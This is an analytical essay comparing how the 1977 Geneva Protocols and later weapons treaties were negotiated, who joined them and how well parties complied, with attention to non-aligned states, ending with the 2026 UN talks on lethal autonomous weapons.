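France told its allies in 1978 that it would not become a party, but it joined Protocol II in 1984 and Protocol I in 2001. Britain ratified both in 1998. Both countries attached statements to Protocol I. France stated that the Protocol covers only conventional weapons. Britain excluded nuclear weapons from the new rules and kept a limited right of reprisal against an enemy that makes serious and deliberate attacks on civilians, much as American defence officials had wanted in 1977. It also declared that it would not be bound by a liberation movement's undertaking unless Britain itself had recognised the movement as genuine.

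Fourteen parties to Protocol I have a formal reservation on the Swiss list. Ten are in Western Europe or North America, and only three (Mongolia, the Philippines and Saudi Arabia) now belong to the Non-Aligned Movement. Reservations were far more common among states that had been outvoted on parts of the text, although several of the European ones concern only a small point of trial procedure. This count excludes some reservations that were labelled "declarations". Germany, Italy and several non-aligned governments made declarations. Argentina, for example, stated that the articles on guerrillas did not alter the concept of a state's regular army, according to the text in the legal database of WIPO, a UN agency. On this measure, non-aligned states do look more content with what they had joined.

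Many of the Protocols' rules have also come to bind states that never joined, as customary law. Soon after Reagan's decision, Michael Matheson, a State Department lawyer, listed the parts of Protocol I that Washington supported. Washington accepted that armies must not make civilians the object of attack, that civilian losses must not be clearly disproportionate to the military advantage, and that attackers must take all practicable precautions. It rejected the ban on reprisals and the special protection for dams and nuclear power stations. According to the Nautilus Institute, later American military documents treat the Protocol's definition of a military target and its core rules protecting civilians as customary.

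The rules that passed most easily into customary law were therefore those the superpowers had settled in the working group, including their qualifiers. Article 1(4) and the relaxed rules for guerrillas, the two articles into which non-aligned states had put the most effort, have much less support in customary law.

### One accepted declaration in four decades

Article 1(4) affects a war only if the authority representing a people at war with a party to the Protocol declares, under Article 96(3), that it will apply the Conventions and the Protocol. Both sides then have the same rights and duties.

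The African National Congress made a declaration in 1980, the Palestine Liberation Organization in 1989 and the National Democratic Front of the Philippines in 1996 (OUPblog, 2018). Switzerland did not accept any of them as valid. The reason seems to be that each movement was fighting a state that had not joined Protocol I. South Africa did not join until 1995 and the Philippines until 2012, and Israel still has not joined.

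On 23 June 2015 Switzerland received a declaration from the Polisario Front, which seeks independence for Western Sahara, and announced that it had the effects set out in Article 96(3). The declaration was possible because Morocco had ratified the Protocol four years earlier. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Protocole additionnel aux Conventions de Genève du 12 août 1949* (2015), which lists all such declarations, contains only this one.

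Israel's delegate predicted in 1977 that no government would apply the article to itself, and this has largely proved correct. States that expected a liberation movement to use the article against them mostly did not join the Protocol until the danger had passed. The struggles in southern Africa that the sponsors had in mind ended without the article ever coming into operation there. The article was a symbolic gain for delegates from movements and new states, who cared about having the law recognise their cause, but it has had almost no effect on how any war was fought.

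### Joining is not obeying

Nearly every state has accepted the basic law of war, but civilians still suffer in about 130 conflicts. Humanity in War, an initiative by the ICRC and a group of governments, calls adherence to the most basic rules "shockingly insufficient". A UN report on children in conflict, described in Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Reports Record Violations of Children in Conflict* (2026), counted nearly 25,000 child victims in 2025. For the first time, government forces rather than armed groups were the main perpetrators. In November 2026, the ICRC's *More than 160 states developed practical steps to uphold humanity in war* (2026) presented new guidance on respecting the law, a sign that governments still like to help write such texts.

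Syria and Sudan both pressed for stricter rules in Geneva, but Syria never joined Protocol II. Protocol I does not cover civil wars, so neither treaty applied when the Syrian government bombed its own towns after 2011. Sudan joined both Protocols in 2006. UN investigators have found that both the army and its paramilitary rival committed grave crimes against civilians in the civil war that began there in 2023. The Soviet Union ratified the Protocols in 1989. Since 2022 Russia has been at war with Ukraine, also a party, and the International Criminal Court has issued arrest warrants for senior Russian officials over strikes on the Ukrainian electricity grid.

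Examples of breaches cannot show whether a treaty has any effect, because nobody can know how those governments would have fought without it. To test for an effect, the political scientists Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco compared the intentional killing of civilians across wars between states from 1900 to 2003 in *Covenants without the Sword* (2006). They found no evidence that states that had accepted the relevant treaties killed fewer civilians than other states. Military circumstances, such as whether a war was one of attrition, explained much more.

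James Morrow reached a more hopeful answer in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007). He rated each side's conduct towards its enemy in wars between states from 1900 to 1991, separately for nine subjects including chemical weapons, prisoners and the treatment of civilians. Opponents tended to match each other's behaviour, and did so more closely when both had ratified the relevant treaty. Democracies that had ratified were also more likely to comply. States complied better on matters that commanders can control from the top, such as chemical weapons, than on those where any soldier can break the rule.

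The two studies contradict each other less than they appear to, since Morrow also found the law weakest on civilian killing. Neither study offers much evidence about the Protocols. In the Falklands, Iran-Iraq, Lebanon and Gulf wars, at least one of the main belligerents had not joined Protocol I. A study of wars up to 1991 therefore contains almost no case in which the Protocol bound both enemies, and Morrow's findings suggest that treaties work best when they bind both sides.

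Hyeran Jo and Catarina Thomson studied whether governments and rebels in internal wars between 1991 and 2006 let the ICRC visit their detainees. Access was more likely where a warring party depended on the approval of its own people or of foreign governments. This supports a role for legitimacy in compliance, but the parties wanted others to see them as legitimate. The ownership argument requires that they see the law itself as legitimate because of who made it.

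Tanisha Fazal argues in *Wars of Law* (2018) that who makes the law does affect whether it is obeyed, though she has soldiers in mind rather than small states. Military officers had a large part in writing the early laws of war. Over time, civilian lawyers and humanitarian organisations took over more of the work, and the law came to demand more than many armies were ready to accept. Fazal connects this to the fact that governments have almost stopped declaring war, partly to avoid admitting that the full body of law applies. If she is right, a conference can include every state and still leave out the people whose conduct the law is meant to change. Many non-aligned delegations in Geneva were small enough for that to be a real concern. The American reversal complicates her argument, because three generals sat on the American delegation and NATO's officers approved the text, yet the Joint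 Chiefs turned against it eight years later.

None of the four studies records which states took part in drafting, so none measures whether drafters obeyed better than similar states that were absent. That comparison would be hard to make for 1977 because most governments attended the Geneva conference. The few states formed since then that have fought major wars, such as Eritrea and South Sudan, differ from older states in many ways besides their absence from the conference.

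## What do later weapons treaties show?

Later weapons treaties allow a rough comparison between states that helped draft them and states that did not, because governments wrote them under different decision rules and with different states taking part. Two of these treaties cover the same weapon, the anti-personnel landmine.

### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

The CCW came out of the Geneva conference's committee on weapons. In February 1974 Egypt, Mexico, Norway, Sudan, Sweden, Switzerland and Yugoslavia gave the committee a paper proposing limits on incendiary weapons, fragmentation weapons, small-calibre bullets, landmines and flechettes, which are small darts released in large numbers. The ICRC then held two meetings of government experts, at Lucerne in the autumn of 1974 and at Lugano early in 1976. Some experts wanted to ban some of the weapons. Others thought bans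 were unachievable and preferred to restrict how armies used the weapons, and the ICRC agreed with this second group. Its vice-president, Jean Pictet, told the Lugano meeting that he preferred "relatively minor results which meet with general agreements" to projects that looked dazzling on paper and were worthless in practice.

Mathews (2001), in *The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, points out that the weapons committee decided by consensus, although the full conference could decide by a two-thirds vote. In 1977 the majority failed to get a permanent weapons committee, and the UN conference that took over the subject kept the consensus rule. It met in 1979 and 1980, with 82 states at one session and 76 at the other, far fewer than the 125 or so that came to Geneva in 1974.

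The 1979–80 UN conference on conventional weapons produced a framework treaty with three protocols. Supporters of strict rules had wanted to ban a range of fragmentation weapons, but the treaty banned only those whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, which hardly any army used. They had also wanted a ban on landmines and booby traps, but got detailed rules on where and how to lay them. The rules on incendiary weapons such as napalm protected civilians but not soldiers. Fuel-air explosives and small-calibre bullets were left out. Belgium, Canada, France, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands and West Germany proposed a committee of experts to look into compliance, but that also failed to win consensus. The rules applied only to international wars.

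It is hard to say who gave way on which clause of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Carnahan, an American air force lawyer who took part in the negotiations, noted in *Certain Conventional Weapons Convention* that there is hardly any meaningful public record of them. Another participant, whose history is introduced in Article 36's *The CCW and the history of controlling conventional weapons*, found that militarised states often got humanitarian proposals rejected or watered down. Article 36 campaigns for weapons bans, but Mathews, who thinks the CCW is worth keeping, also describes the result as a major disappointment for its proponents.

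Few states joined the CCW quickly. It took effect in December 1983 with 20 parties and still had only 29 at the end of 1991. Mathews explains that many developing countries thought the treaty not worth ratifying, while several strong military powers did not want to be bound by it. Egypt and Sudan, which had sponsored the 1974 paper, signed the CCW but never ratified it. Nigeria and Vietnam did the same. These governments had taken part from the beginning and had largely lost, so their failure to ratify counts against Franck's view that a fair hearing produces acceptance. Ghana's early ratification of the 1977 Protocols, after a similar defeat, supports his view.

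Interest revived in the 1990s because of landmines, which armies and rebels had used in huge numbers during the previous decade. By one estimate, mines were then killing or severely injuring as many as 27,000 people a year, most of them civilians. The CCW's parties met to review the treaty in 1995 and 1996. The number of states that wanted a total ban grew from about twenty to forty during the review, but the consensus rule kept them from getting one. After 27 months of meetings, the parties agreed on an amended protocol that covered internal wars, banned undetectable anti-personnel mines and required armies to fence and monitor long-lasting ones. The ICRC called it "woefully inadequate".

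The same review conference, under the same rule, agreed to a complete ban on laser weapons designed to blind. Several countries had been developing such lasers, but none had used them in battle. The American government first opposed the ban and then supported it, after 51 members of Congress wrote that they dreaded seeing American soldiers come home blind. Consensus therefore did not always produce weak rules. In this case the powerful states had little to lose and thought their own troops would benefit.

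States have also used the veto to protect strict rules. In 2011 the United States and other large producers backed a CCW protocol that would have banned only some cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. About fifty states rejected it, many because they had already accepted a full ban in another treaty and feared that a weaker text would make the weapons it still allowed seem acceptable.

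Maresca reports in *Second Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* that the parties extended the treaty to internal wars in 2001. Two years later they added a protocol that requires the government in control of an area to clear unexploded munitions there, according to the Arms Control Association's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) At a Glance*. The parties have not agreed on a new protocol since then, and the talks on autonomous weapons are their latest attempt to do so.

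Roughly 65 members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a little over half, are among the CCW's 128 parties. The gaps in membership are widest in Africa and parts of Asia. About half of Africa's states have not joined, including Ethiopia, Kenya, Angola and Mozambique, and neither have Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Iran. Non-parties can follow CCW negotiations only as observers, without the veto that every party has.

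Little is known about how well the parties comply, because most of the CCW has no system of reports or inspections. Mathews thinks the rules were sound and would have prevented much suffering if armies had followed them. He may be right about the wording, but without checks it is difficult to identify the governments that ignore the rules. Human Rights Watch has documented attacks with incendiary weapons on Syrian towns by the Syrian-Russian military alliance. Russia is a party to the protocol on incendiary weapons, but the treaty gave other parties no way to investigate.

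### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention was also negotiated by consensus, yet it bans a whole class of weapon, requires states to destroy their stocks and provides for inspections to check compliance. The Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, set up a group on chemical weapons in 1980 and in 1984 authorised it to begin full negotiations. Non-aligned members and Sweden held 21 of the Conference's 40 seats at the time. Only seven members were African: Algeria, Egypt, Ethiopia, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Zaire. Other governments could attend as observers.

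Non-aligned delegations cared a great deal about equal treatment, and an American plan threatened it. In 1989 the United States offered to destroy 98% of its chemical weapons within eight years of the treaty taking effect, but wanted to keep the last 2% until every state capable of making such weapons had joined. It also wanted to keep the right to retaliate in kind. Critics objected that the plan, like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would let some states keep weapons that others had to give up. In May 1991, after the Gulf War, President Bush dropped both demands. From then on, negotiators worked on a single set of duties for all states.

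Trade caused a longer argument. Iraq had bought ingredients for its chemical weapons abroad, and in 1985 a group of mainly Western suppliers, known as the Australia Group, began to coordinate controls on such exports. Developing countries complained that the controls held back their chemical industries and wanted the convention to end them for trade between parties. The Western governments would not disband the group, but Article XI forbids trade restrictions that are incompatible with the convention's obligations and requires parties to review their export rules. In August 1992 Australia announced that the group's members would review their controls, with the aim of lifting them for parties in full compliance. This promise helped win agreement on the text, though the controls still exist and Iran and others have complained about them ever since.

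The main powers changed their minds about inspections while negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention. An American draft of 1984 would have required states to open any site at short notice. Later the United States began to worry about its own military secrets, and several developing countries feared that rivals would use such inspections to harass them. The final text lets any party request a "challenge inspection" of another party's territory. The inspected state may negotiate how much the inspectors see, and the treaty's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours if three-quarters of its members, or 31, vote to do so.

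In 1992 the German chairman, Adolf von Wagner, replaced the remaining bracketed passages of the draft Chemical Weapons Convention with compromises of his own and presented the result as a package. Several non-aligned delegations disliked parts of it, but none blocked it. The UN General Assembly adopted the convention on 30 November 1992 (Maslen and Herby, *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, 1998). It did so without a vote, and 130 states signed at Paris in January 1993.

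The Chemical Weapons Convention now has 193 parties. Israel has signed without ratifying, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not joined. Egypt, which links joining to the issue of Israel's nuclear weapons, is the only one of the 21 non-aligned and neutral drafters, or their successors, that stayed out. Dozens of African, Caribbean and Pacific states that had no seat in the negotiations joined as fully as those that did. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a share in drafting matters greatly for uptake.

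Negotiators could reach consensus on such a strict text largely because the states with the most chemical weapons no longer wanted them. Soldiers in masks and protective suits can fight through a gas attack, a change in the wind can carry the gas back over the side that released it, and both superpowers had nuclear weapons as a deterrent. In June 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each. Iraq's gas attacks on Iranian troops and Kurdish civilians in the 1980s had also convinced both governments that the weapons were spreading to governments they did not trust. The 1925 Geneva Protocol had already banned the use of gas in war, although many states had reserved the right to reply in kind.

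The convention also rewards members and penalises outsiders. Since April 2000 parties may not trade the more dangerous industrial chemicals with states outside the convention, and they must obtain certificates stating how outsiders will use certain others. In 1997 the American chemical industry warned the Senate that staying out could cost the industry up to $600 million a year in sales. A member threatened with gas can ask the others for protective equipment and medical help. These arrangements resemble the change in the tanker rules that Downs and colleagues praised, because inspectors can see the plants and companies lose money if their governments refuse to cooperate. They are also consistent with the finding by Bernauer and colleagues that offers of assistance attract members and monitoring does not drive them away.

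Compliance has been good where states declared what they had. Eight parties declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and inspectors verified the destruction of all of it, the last in the United States in July 2023. India and Pakistan had jointly stated in 1992 that neither possessed chemical weapons, but after India ratified, it declared about a thousand tonnes, which it finished destroying in 2009.

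The Chemical Weapons Convention has been less effective against hidden weapons. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and under the threat of American air strikes, but international investigators later found that its forces had kept using sarin and chlorine. No party has ever requested a challenge inspection, even of Syria. In 2021 the parties suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, which they could do because the convention allows decisions by a two-thirds majority when members cannot agree. Its drafters had needed consensus, and under that rule Syria or Russia could have blocked the suspension.

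### The Mine Ban Treaty

When the CCW review ended in May 1996 without a ban on mines, Canada announced a meeting for states that wanted one. About fifty came to Ottawa that October. At the close, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised most delegates by inviting every government to come back and sign a finished treaty before the end of 1997. Austria wrote the drafts. Officials from 111 governments discussed the first draft in Vienna in February 1997, and 121 countries attended a meeting on verification in Bonn in April.

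Of the 156 states at a conference in Brussels in June, 97 signed a declaration in favour of a comprehensive ban. Any state could attend the final negotiation in Oslo that September, but Maslen and Herby, who served on the ICRC's delegation, explain that only states that supported the declaration could vote. Russia and other doubters could only observe. The organisers copied their rules of procedure from the 1974-77 conference, including the two-thirds majority where consensus proved impossible.

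African governments had prepared for the Oslo conference. The ICRC held a seminar for southern African states in Harare in April 1997, and in May experts from 40 member states of the Organisation of African Unity met at Kempton Park, near Johannesburg, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Africa Landmines Conference* (1997). Maresca (2009), in *OAU Conference on a Landmine-free Africa*, suggests that people may look back on the Kempton Park meeting as the turning point of the whole process. The core group behind the ban included Angola, South Africa, Mexico, Nicaragua and the Philippines, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Adoption of the Convention*. Jacob Selebi of South Africa chaired the Oslo conference.

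Velin (1997), in *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process*, an account from the time, reports that African states made up about a third of the participants in Oslo and stayed united, so no concession to the United States could win a two-thirds majority. This gave them the kind of "blocking third" that British officials had counted on for the West in 1973. The conference never voted. Selebi and his assistants judged where the majority of opinion lay and moved on, which they could do because every delegation knew the likely result of a vote. Rutherford (1999), in *The Hague and Ottawa Conventions*, describes the treaty as negotiated by majority voting, which was the rule but not what happened in practice.

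The United States had joined the talks in August, to general surprise. It asked for an exception for Korea, permission to keep a system that drops anti-personnel mines together with anti-tank mines, a long delay before the ban applied and a right to withdraw if attacked. Australia, Germany and Spain were willing to accept some of these terms, but the majority refused, and the American delegation pulled out rather than force a vote it would lose. Delegates told Velin that weakening the text for the United States would not have brought in China or Russia.

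Broad participation pushed the text in both directions, as the successive versions show.

| Issue | First Austrian draft, 1996 | Treaty as adopted, 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Mines "primarily" designed to be set off by a person, as in the CCW | The word "primarily" removed |
| Destroying stocks | Within one year | Within four years |
| Clearing mined land | Within five years | Within ten years, with extensions |
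| Ban on use | Absolute | Absolute, after the conference rejected several exceptions |

The loophole in the definition closed because the most active states, the ICRC and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (a coalition of private groups) kept pressing to close it. The deadlines slipped because some governments wanted more time. Velin names Chile, Spain and Finland as asking for much longer than four years to destroy their stocks. Germany favoured detailed verification, while Mexico opposed it. The treaty provides for annual reports and a procedure for asking questions, but not routine inspections. The ICRC had advised governments not to let verification hold up the ban, since armies had largely respected earlier bans on particular weapons even without inspections.

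The Mine Ban Treaty allows no reservations. It opened for signature in Ottawa in December 1997, and Africa Confidential's *Africa's role* (1997) counts 39 African states among the 122 that signed at once. It took effect in March 1999. By June 2001 it had 117 parties, according to Mathews, while the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which had opened 16 years earlier, had 85 and its amended mines protocol had 59.

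The best comparison available here is between the Mine Ban Treaty and the CCW, since both cover landmines and are open to the same governments. About half of Africa's states belong to the CCW, while all except Egypt, Libya and Morocco belong to the Mine Ban Treaty. Angola and Mozambique, which Velin names among the most heavily mined countries in the world, have joined the stricter Mine Ban Treaty but not the CCW. Taking part in the negotiations seems to have mattered, but mostly because it produced a text that mined countries wanted. Both the Mine Ban Treaty and the CCW's amended mines protocol require parties to help with clearance if they are able, but only the Mine Ban Treaty bans the mines outright and adds a duty to help care for victims. Even an African government that sent nobody to Oslo would have had good reason to prefer it.

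Helping to draft the treaty did not guarantee compliance, either. Angola was in the core group and signed in Ottawa, but its army kept laying mines in the civil war until the fighting ended in 2002. The country ratified the treaty later that year. Angola and Mozambique also waited until their wars were over to accept Protocol II.

The overall record is still strong. According to figures from *Landmine Monitor*, the campaign's yearly survey, cited in Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all, and 32 parties have cleared all their known minefields. The treaty also seems to have restrained some governments that refused to join. Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) recounts that the United States did not use the banned mines, apart from one incident in Afghanistan in 2002, and did not produce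 new ones or supply any until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. Maslen and Herby recall that most armies came to observe the 1899 ban on expanding "dum-dum" bullets, although two major powers voted against it.

When a state has not joined a treaty, its restraint depends on choices that one official can reverse. On 2 December 2025 the American defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, cancelled the 2022 limits on landmines and let commanders decide where to use mines that deactivate themselves after a time. Russia has used mines on a large scale in Ukraine. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports new use by Myanmar, North Korea and Iran, and by armed groups in a dozen countries. Mines and unexploded munitions killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, and 84% of them were civilians. The CCW's amended protocol is still useful because India, Pakistan, China, Russia and the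 United States have all joined it, and it at least requires them to mark and monitor their minefields.

### Five withdrawals and a suspension

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty on 27 December 2025. According to the mine clearance charity MAG, the date for Finland was 10 January 2026 and the date for Poland was 20 February 2026. All five cited the threat from Russia. Abramson calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines again.

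The Mine Ban Treaty does not let a state leave during an armed conflict, so Ukraine, which is at war, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty's operation instead. That December, the other parties replied that the treaty does not allow suspension, but they cannot enforce this view. *Landmine Monitor* found that Ukraine had been using mines.

None of the five states that left had been prominent in making the treaty. Finland attended the Oslo conference only as an observer and joined in 2012. Poland signed in 1997 but did not ratify until 2012. Lithuania ratified in 2003, and Estonia and Latvia, which never signed, acceded in 2004 and 2005. Norway, which hosted the conference and also borders Russia, has stayed. This pattern fits the ownership argument, but Norway's border with Russia is less than 200 kilometres long and lies in the Arctic, whereas Finland's is over 1,300 kilometres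 long. Fear of Russia made Finland and Poland slow to join and later made them leave, so their small part in the drafting may have resulted from that fear rather than caused them to leave.

The treaty's text and drafting history were the same in 2025 as in 2012, but the five governments had changed their estimate of how useful mines would be against a Russian invasion. This is the closest thing to an experiment in the record of these treaties, and it favours military value as the explanation.

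No non-aligned state has withdrawn from the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention. At the parties' meeting in December 2025, New Zealand, speaking for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that the final report's expression of "regret" over the withdrawals was too mild. The Marshall Islands and Tonga joined in 2025. Lebanon followed on 1 May 2026, during a regional crisis, bringing the total to 162 parties, according to the convention's *Lebanon Joins Global Anti-Landmine Treaty* (2026). Thirty-five states are not parties, including the five that withdrew, and about 20 of them belong to the Non-Aligned Movement. Most of these are in Asia and the Middle East, and several, such as India, Pakistan, Vietnam and Iran, have fought wars with a neighbour.

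### The Arms Trade Treaty

States twice failed to adopt the Arms Trade Treaty by consensus before they adopted it by vote. The treaty was meant to set common standards for exports of conventional weapons, from tanks and warships to rifles. In 2006 a group of governments that included Argentina, Costa Rica and Kenya brought the proposal to the General Assembly, where 153 states voted to start work and only the United States voted against. The United States, the largest exporter, reversed its position in 2009 under the Obama administration, on condition that the negotiating conference worked by consensus, which gave every state a veto.

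The first conference on the Arms Trade Treaty, in July 2012, ended without an agreed text after the United States asked for more time and Russia agreed. On the last day of the second, in March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria formally objected to the text. Mexico, supported by several delegations, argued that the United Nations had never defined consensus and that three states should not be able to stop the rest. Russia rejected this interpretation. The sponsors then took the unchanged text to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 2 April by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The two conferences together lasted less than six weeks, while the chemical weapons ban took eight years to draft.

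All three opponents and 21 of the 23 states that abstained belonged to the Non-Aligned Movement. The abstainers included some of the world's biggest arms buyers, among them India, Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Indonesia and Qatar. China and Russia, both large exporters, also abstained.

India objected that the treaty was unbalanced. Under the treaty, a government that exports arms must refuse a sale if it knows that the buyer would use them for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. In other cases it must estimate the risk of serious violations and refuse if that risk is "overriding". The exporter makes these judgements alone, and the buyer has no right of appeal. Indian diplomats said that exporting states could use this to break contracts without consequences, and that the text was weak on terrorism and on arms for rebels and other non-state groups. India buys much of its equipment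 abroad and has faced embargoes, so it had wanted firm protection for defence agreements. The final text says that parties may not cite the treaty to cancel such agreements between themselves, but this does not protect a state outside the treaty.

Many African governments judged the same text differently. They worried mainly about rifles and cartridges reaching rebels and criminals, and a treaty that made exporters more careful would help them with little added burden. They wanted the treaty to cover ammunition in full, but it applies the export tests to ammunition without most of the other duties, such as record-keeping.

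The Arms Trade Treaty took effect in December 2014 and has more than 115 parties, about 55 of them non-aligned. China joined in 2020. By the end of 2024, none of the 21 non-aligned states that abstained in the vote on the treaty had ratified it, nor had the three states that voted against it. The United States signed in 2013, and President Trump renounced the signature in 2019. Voting produced a treaty that a consensus rule would have blocked, but many of the governments with the most arms trade to regulate remained outside it.

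Compliance is hard to judge because each exporter applies the test to its own sales. Several parties went on selling arms to Saudi Arabia during its war in Yemen. In 2019 an English court found that Britain had unlawfully failed to assess whether earlier Saudi strikes had broken humanitarian law. The government redid its assessment, described the violations as isolated incidents and resumed the sales the following year. The court applied British licensing rules, which closely resemble the treaty's, so the case shows how much discretion a standard like "overriding risk" leaves to a careful exporter.

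### Six treaties side by side

Supporters of a ban on cluster munitions copied the landmine method, and 107 states adopted their convention in Dublin in 2008. In 2017, open negotiations at the United Nations led to the adoption of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to 1, but no nuclear-armed state took part. Mines Action Canada (2026) gives the current figures for cluster munitions. The non-aligned totals in the table are approximate counts out of the movement's roughly 120 members.

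| Treaty | Who drafted it, and under what rule | What it demands | Parties | Non-aligned parties | Withdrawals | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCW, 1980 | About 80 states, consensus | Mostly limits on use, little checking | 128 | 65 | None | Poorly known |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | 40-member conference, consensus | Total ban, destruction, inspections | 193 | Nearly all | None | Declared stocks destroyed, Syria used gas after joining |
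| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | About 100 supporters of a ban, two-thirds rule, no vote held | Total ban, no reservations, light checking | 162 | 100 | Five in 2025-26 | Good, but Ukraine has used mines |
| Cluster Munitions Convention, 2008 | 107 supporters of a ban, two-thirds rule | Ban on nearly all types, no reservations, light checking | 112 | 65 | Lithuania in 2025 | No confirmed use by a party |
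| Arms Trade Treaty, 2013 | All UN members, consensus, then a General Assembly vote | Exporter assesses risk | Over 115 | 55 | None, but the US disowned its signature | Disputed sales |
| Nuclear weapons ban, 2017 | Over 120 states, two-thirds rule | Total ban | About 75 | 50 | None | No nuclear-armed state has joined |

In the table, treaties with stricter rules do not always have fewer members. The treaty with the toughest inspections has the most parties, and the CCW, which has looser rules, has fewer than the landmine ban. Wide participation in the negotiations does not predict wide membership either. Every UN member could help write the Arms Trade Treaty, and about 60% joined, whereas nearly every state joined the chemical weapons treaty, which was negotiated by forty states.

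Military value better explains which states stay out. Nuclear-armed states refuse to join the nuclear ban because they regard their weapons as essential, and states with a hostile land border are the most likely to want mines. The same pattern holds for the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Mines Action Canada lists Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine as recent users, and none of them belongs to the convention. Thailand used cluster munitions against Cambodia in 2025. Lithuania, the first state to withdraw from the convention, left for the same reason it left the landmine ban.

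A weapon's low military value is not enough to persuade states to join a treaty restricting it, however. Most African states have no blinding lasers and little napalm, and would have lost nothing by joining the CCW, but they had little to gain either. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention get easier trade and a promise of help, and members of the Mine Ban Treaty get money and expertise for clearance and for the care of victims. A foreign ministry with few lawyers will put its effort into treaties that offer its country practical benefits.

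Equal obligations matter a good deal to some governments, but the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that a treaty can attract almost every state without them. By Mathews's count, only four UN members, Cuba, India, Israel and Pakistan, were outside it at the end of 2000. Cuba has since joined, and North Korea has announced its withdrawal. Access to civilian nuclear technology and pressure from both superpowers persuaded many states to accept an arrangement they disliked.

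India's choices help separate these explanations because the same foreign ministry made them all. India sat in the Conference on Disarmament throughout the chemical negotiations, ratified the convention and gave up its stock. It has refused the Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory and the Arms Trade Treaty as unbalanced, which fits the equality explanation. But it also refuses the Mine Ban Treaty, which imposes identical duties on everyone, because its army relies on mines along the border with Pakistan, where it laid them in great numbers in 2001 and 2002. India accepted equal duties only when it could also spare the weapon. It had a real part in drafting both the chemical convention and the 1977 Protocols, but joined only the convention.

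## How have non-aligned states shaped the UN talks on autonomous weapons?

Non-aligned governments were among the first to ask for a treaty on autonomous weapons. They have had to pursue it mainly in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where a single state's objection can block a text. Nearly half of the non-aligned states are not members of the convention.

### The expert group

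After three years of informal meetings, the CCW's parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts in December 2016 (United Nations, *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference*, 2016). The group is "open-ended", so every party may attend, speak and submit papers. Others can only observe, including campaign groups and the 67 or so UN members outside the treaty, about 55 of which belong to the Non-Aligned Movement.

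Observers' participation is also insecure. In November 2024, Russia would agree to confirm the rules for the parties' annual meeting only if the meeting restricted observers, so the parties met informally instead (Varella, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, 2024).

The group's reports list the states present at each session but not how often each one spoke, so the influence of poorer countries can only be judged from indirect signs. Some signs are encouraging. A sponsorship programme pays for some delegates from developing countries to travel, the first chair was an Indian diplomat, Amandeep Gill, and a Brazilian, Flávio Soares Damico, led the group in 2022 and 2023. Other signs are less encouraging. The UN had to cancel the first session, planned for August 2017, because several parties, above all Brazil, had not paid their dues. Uganda presided over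 the 2025 annual meeting, but it lasted 31 minutes and skipped its general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that follows the talks.

The chair of the talks drafts the text. Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands has held the post since 2024, under a 2023 mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Dutch mission in Geneva called this a "carefully crafted formula" (Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). It allowed governments to work on the same text whether or not they wanted a treaty.

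In den Bosch circulated a "rolling text" divided into boxes, took comments and issued a new version, sometimes within a day. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists two revisions of the first box on consecutive days in September 2025. Between sessions he consulted governments, and in January 2026 he met online with observers, including states outside the treaty (Acheson, *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, 2026). A United Nations transcript shows that at the final session he handed out a draft report in the morning, heard first reactions and then began reading it with the delegations one subsection at a time.

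This resembles the method Baxter used in 1974, with the large difference that In den Bosch's group, unlike Baxter's committee, could not settle a disputed passage by voting. The group worked on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", which appears at the top of the version of 18 December 2025 (GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025)). A delegation that disliked one paragraph could therefore hold up all the others.

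According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, most states wanted to delete the word "lethal" from the description of the weapons, but China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping it because it appears in the group's title and mandate. A rule limited to lethal systems might miss a weapon built to destroy equipment, or one that its maker describes as non-lethal. Austria warned in September 2025 that adopting a poor definition for the sake of consensus could damage the subject for decades. The United States answered that the group could have both quality and consensus (Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*). The December version of the text still included the word "lethal".

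By the following summer Belgium was warning against a "consensus spree" of deleting paragraphs, according to WILPF, the women's peace organisation that runs Reaching Critical Will. The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026 (United Nations (2026)). Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called it a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Løvold calls the report heavily watered down and blames the United States and Russia. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report did not reflect all the progress made but was enough to start negotiations.

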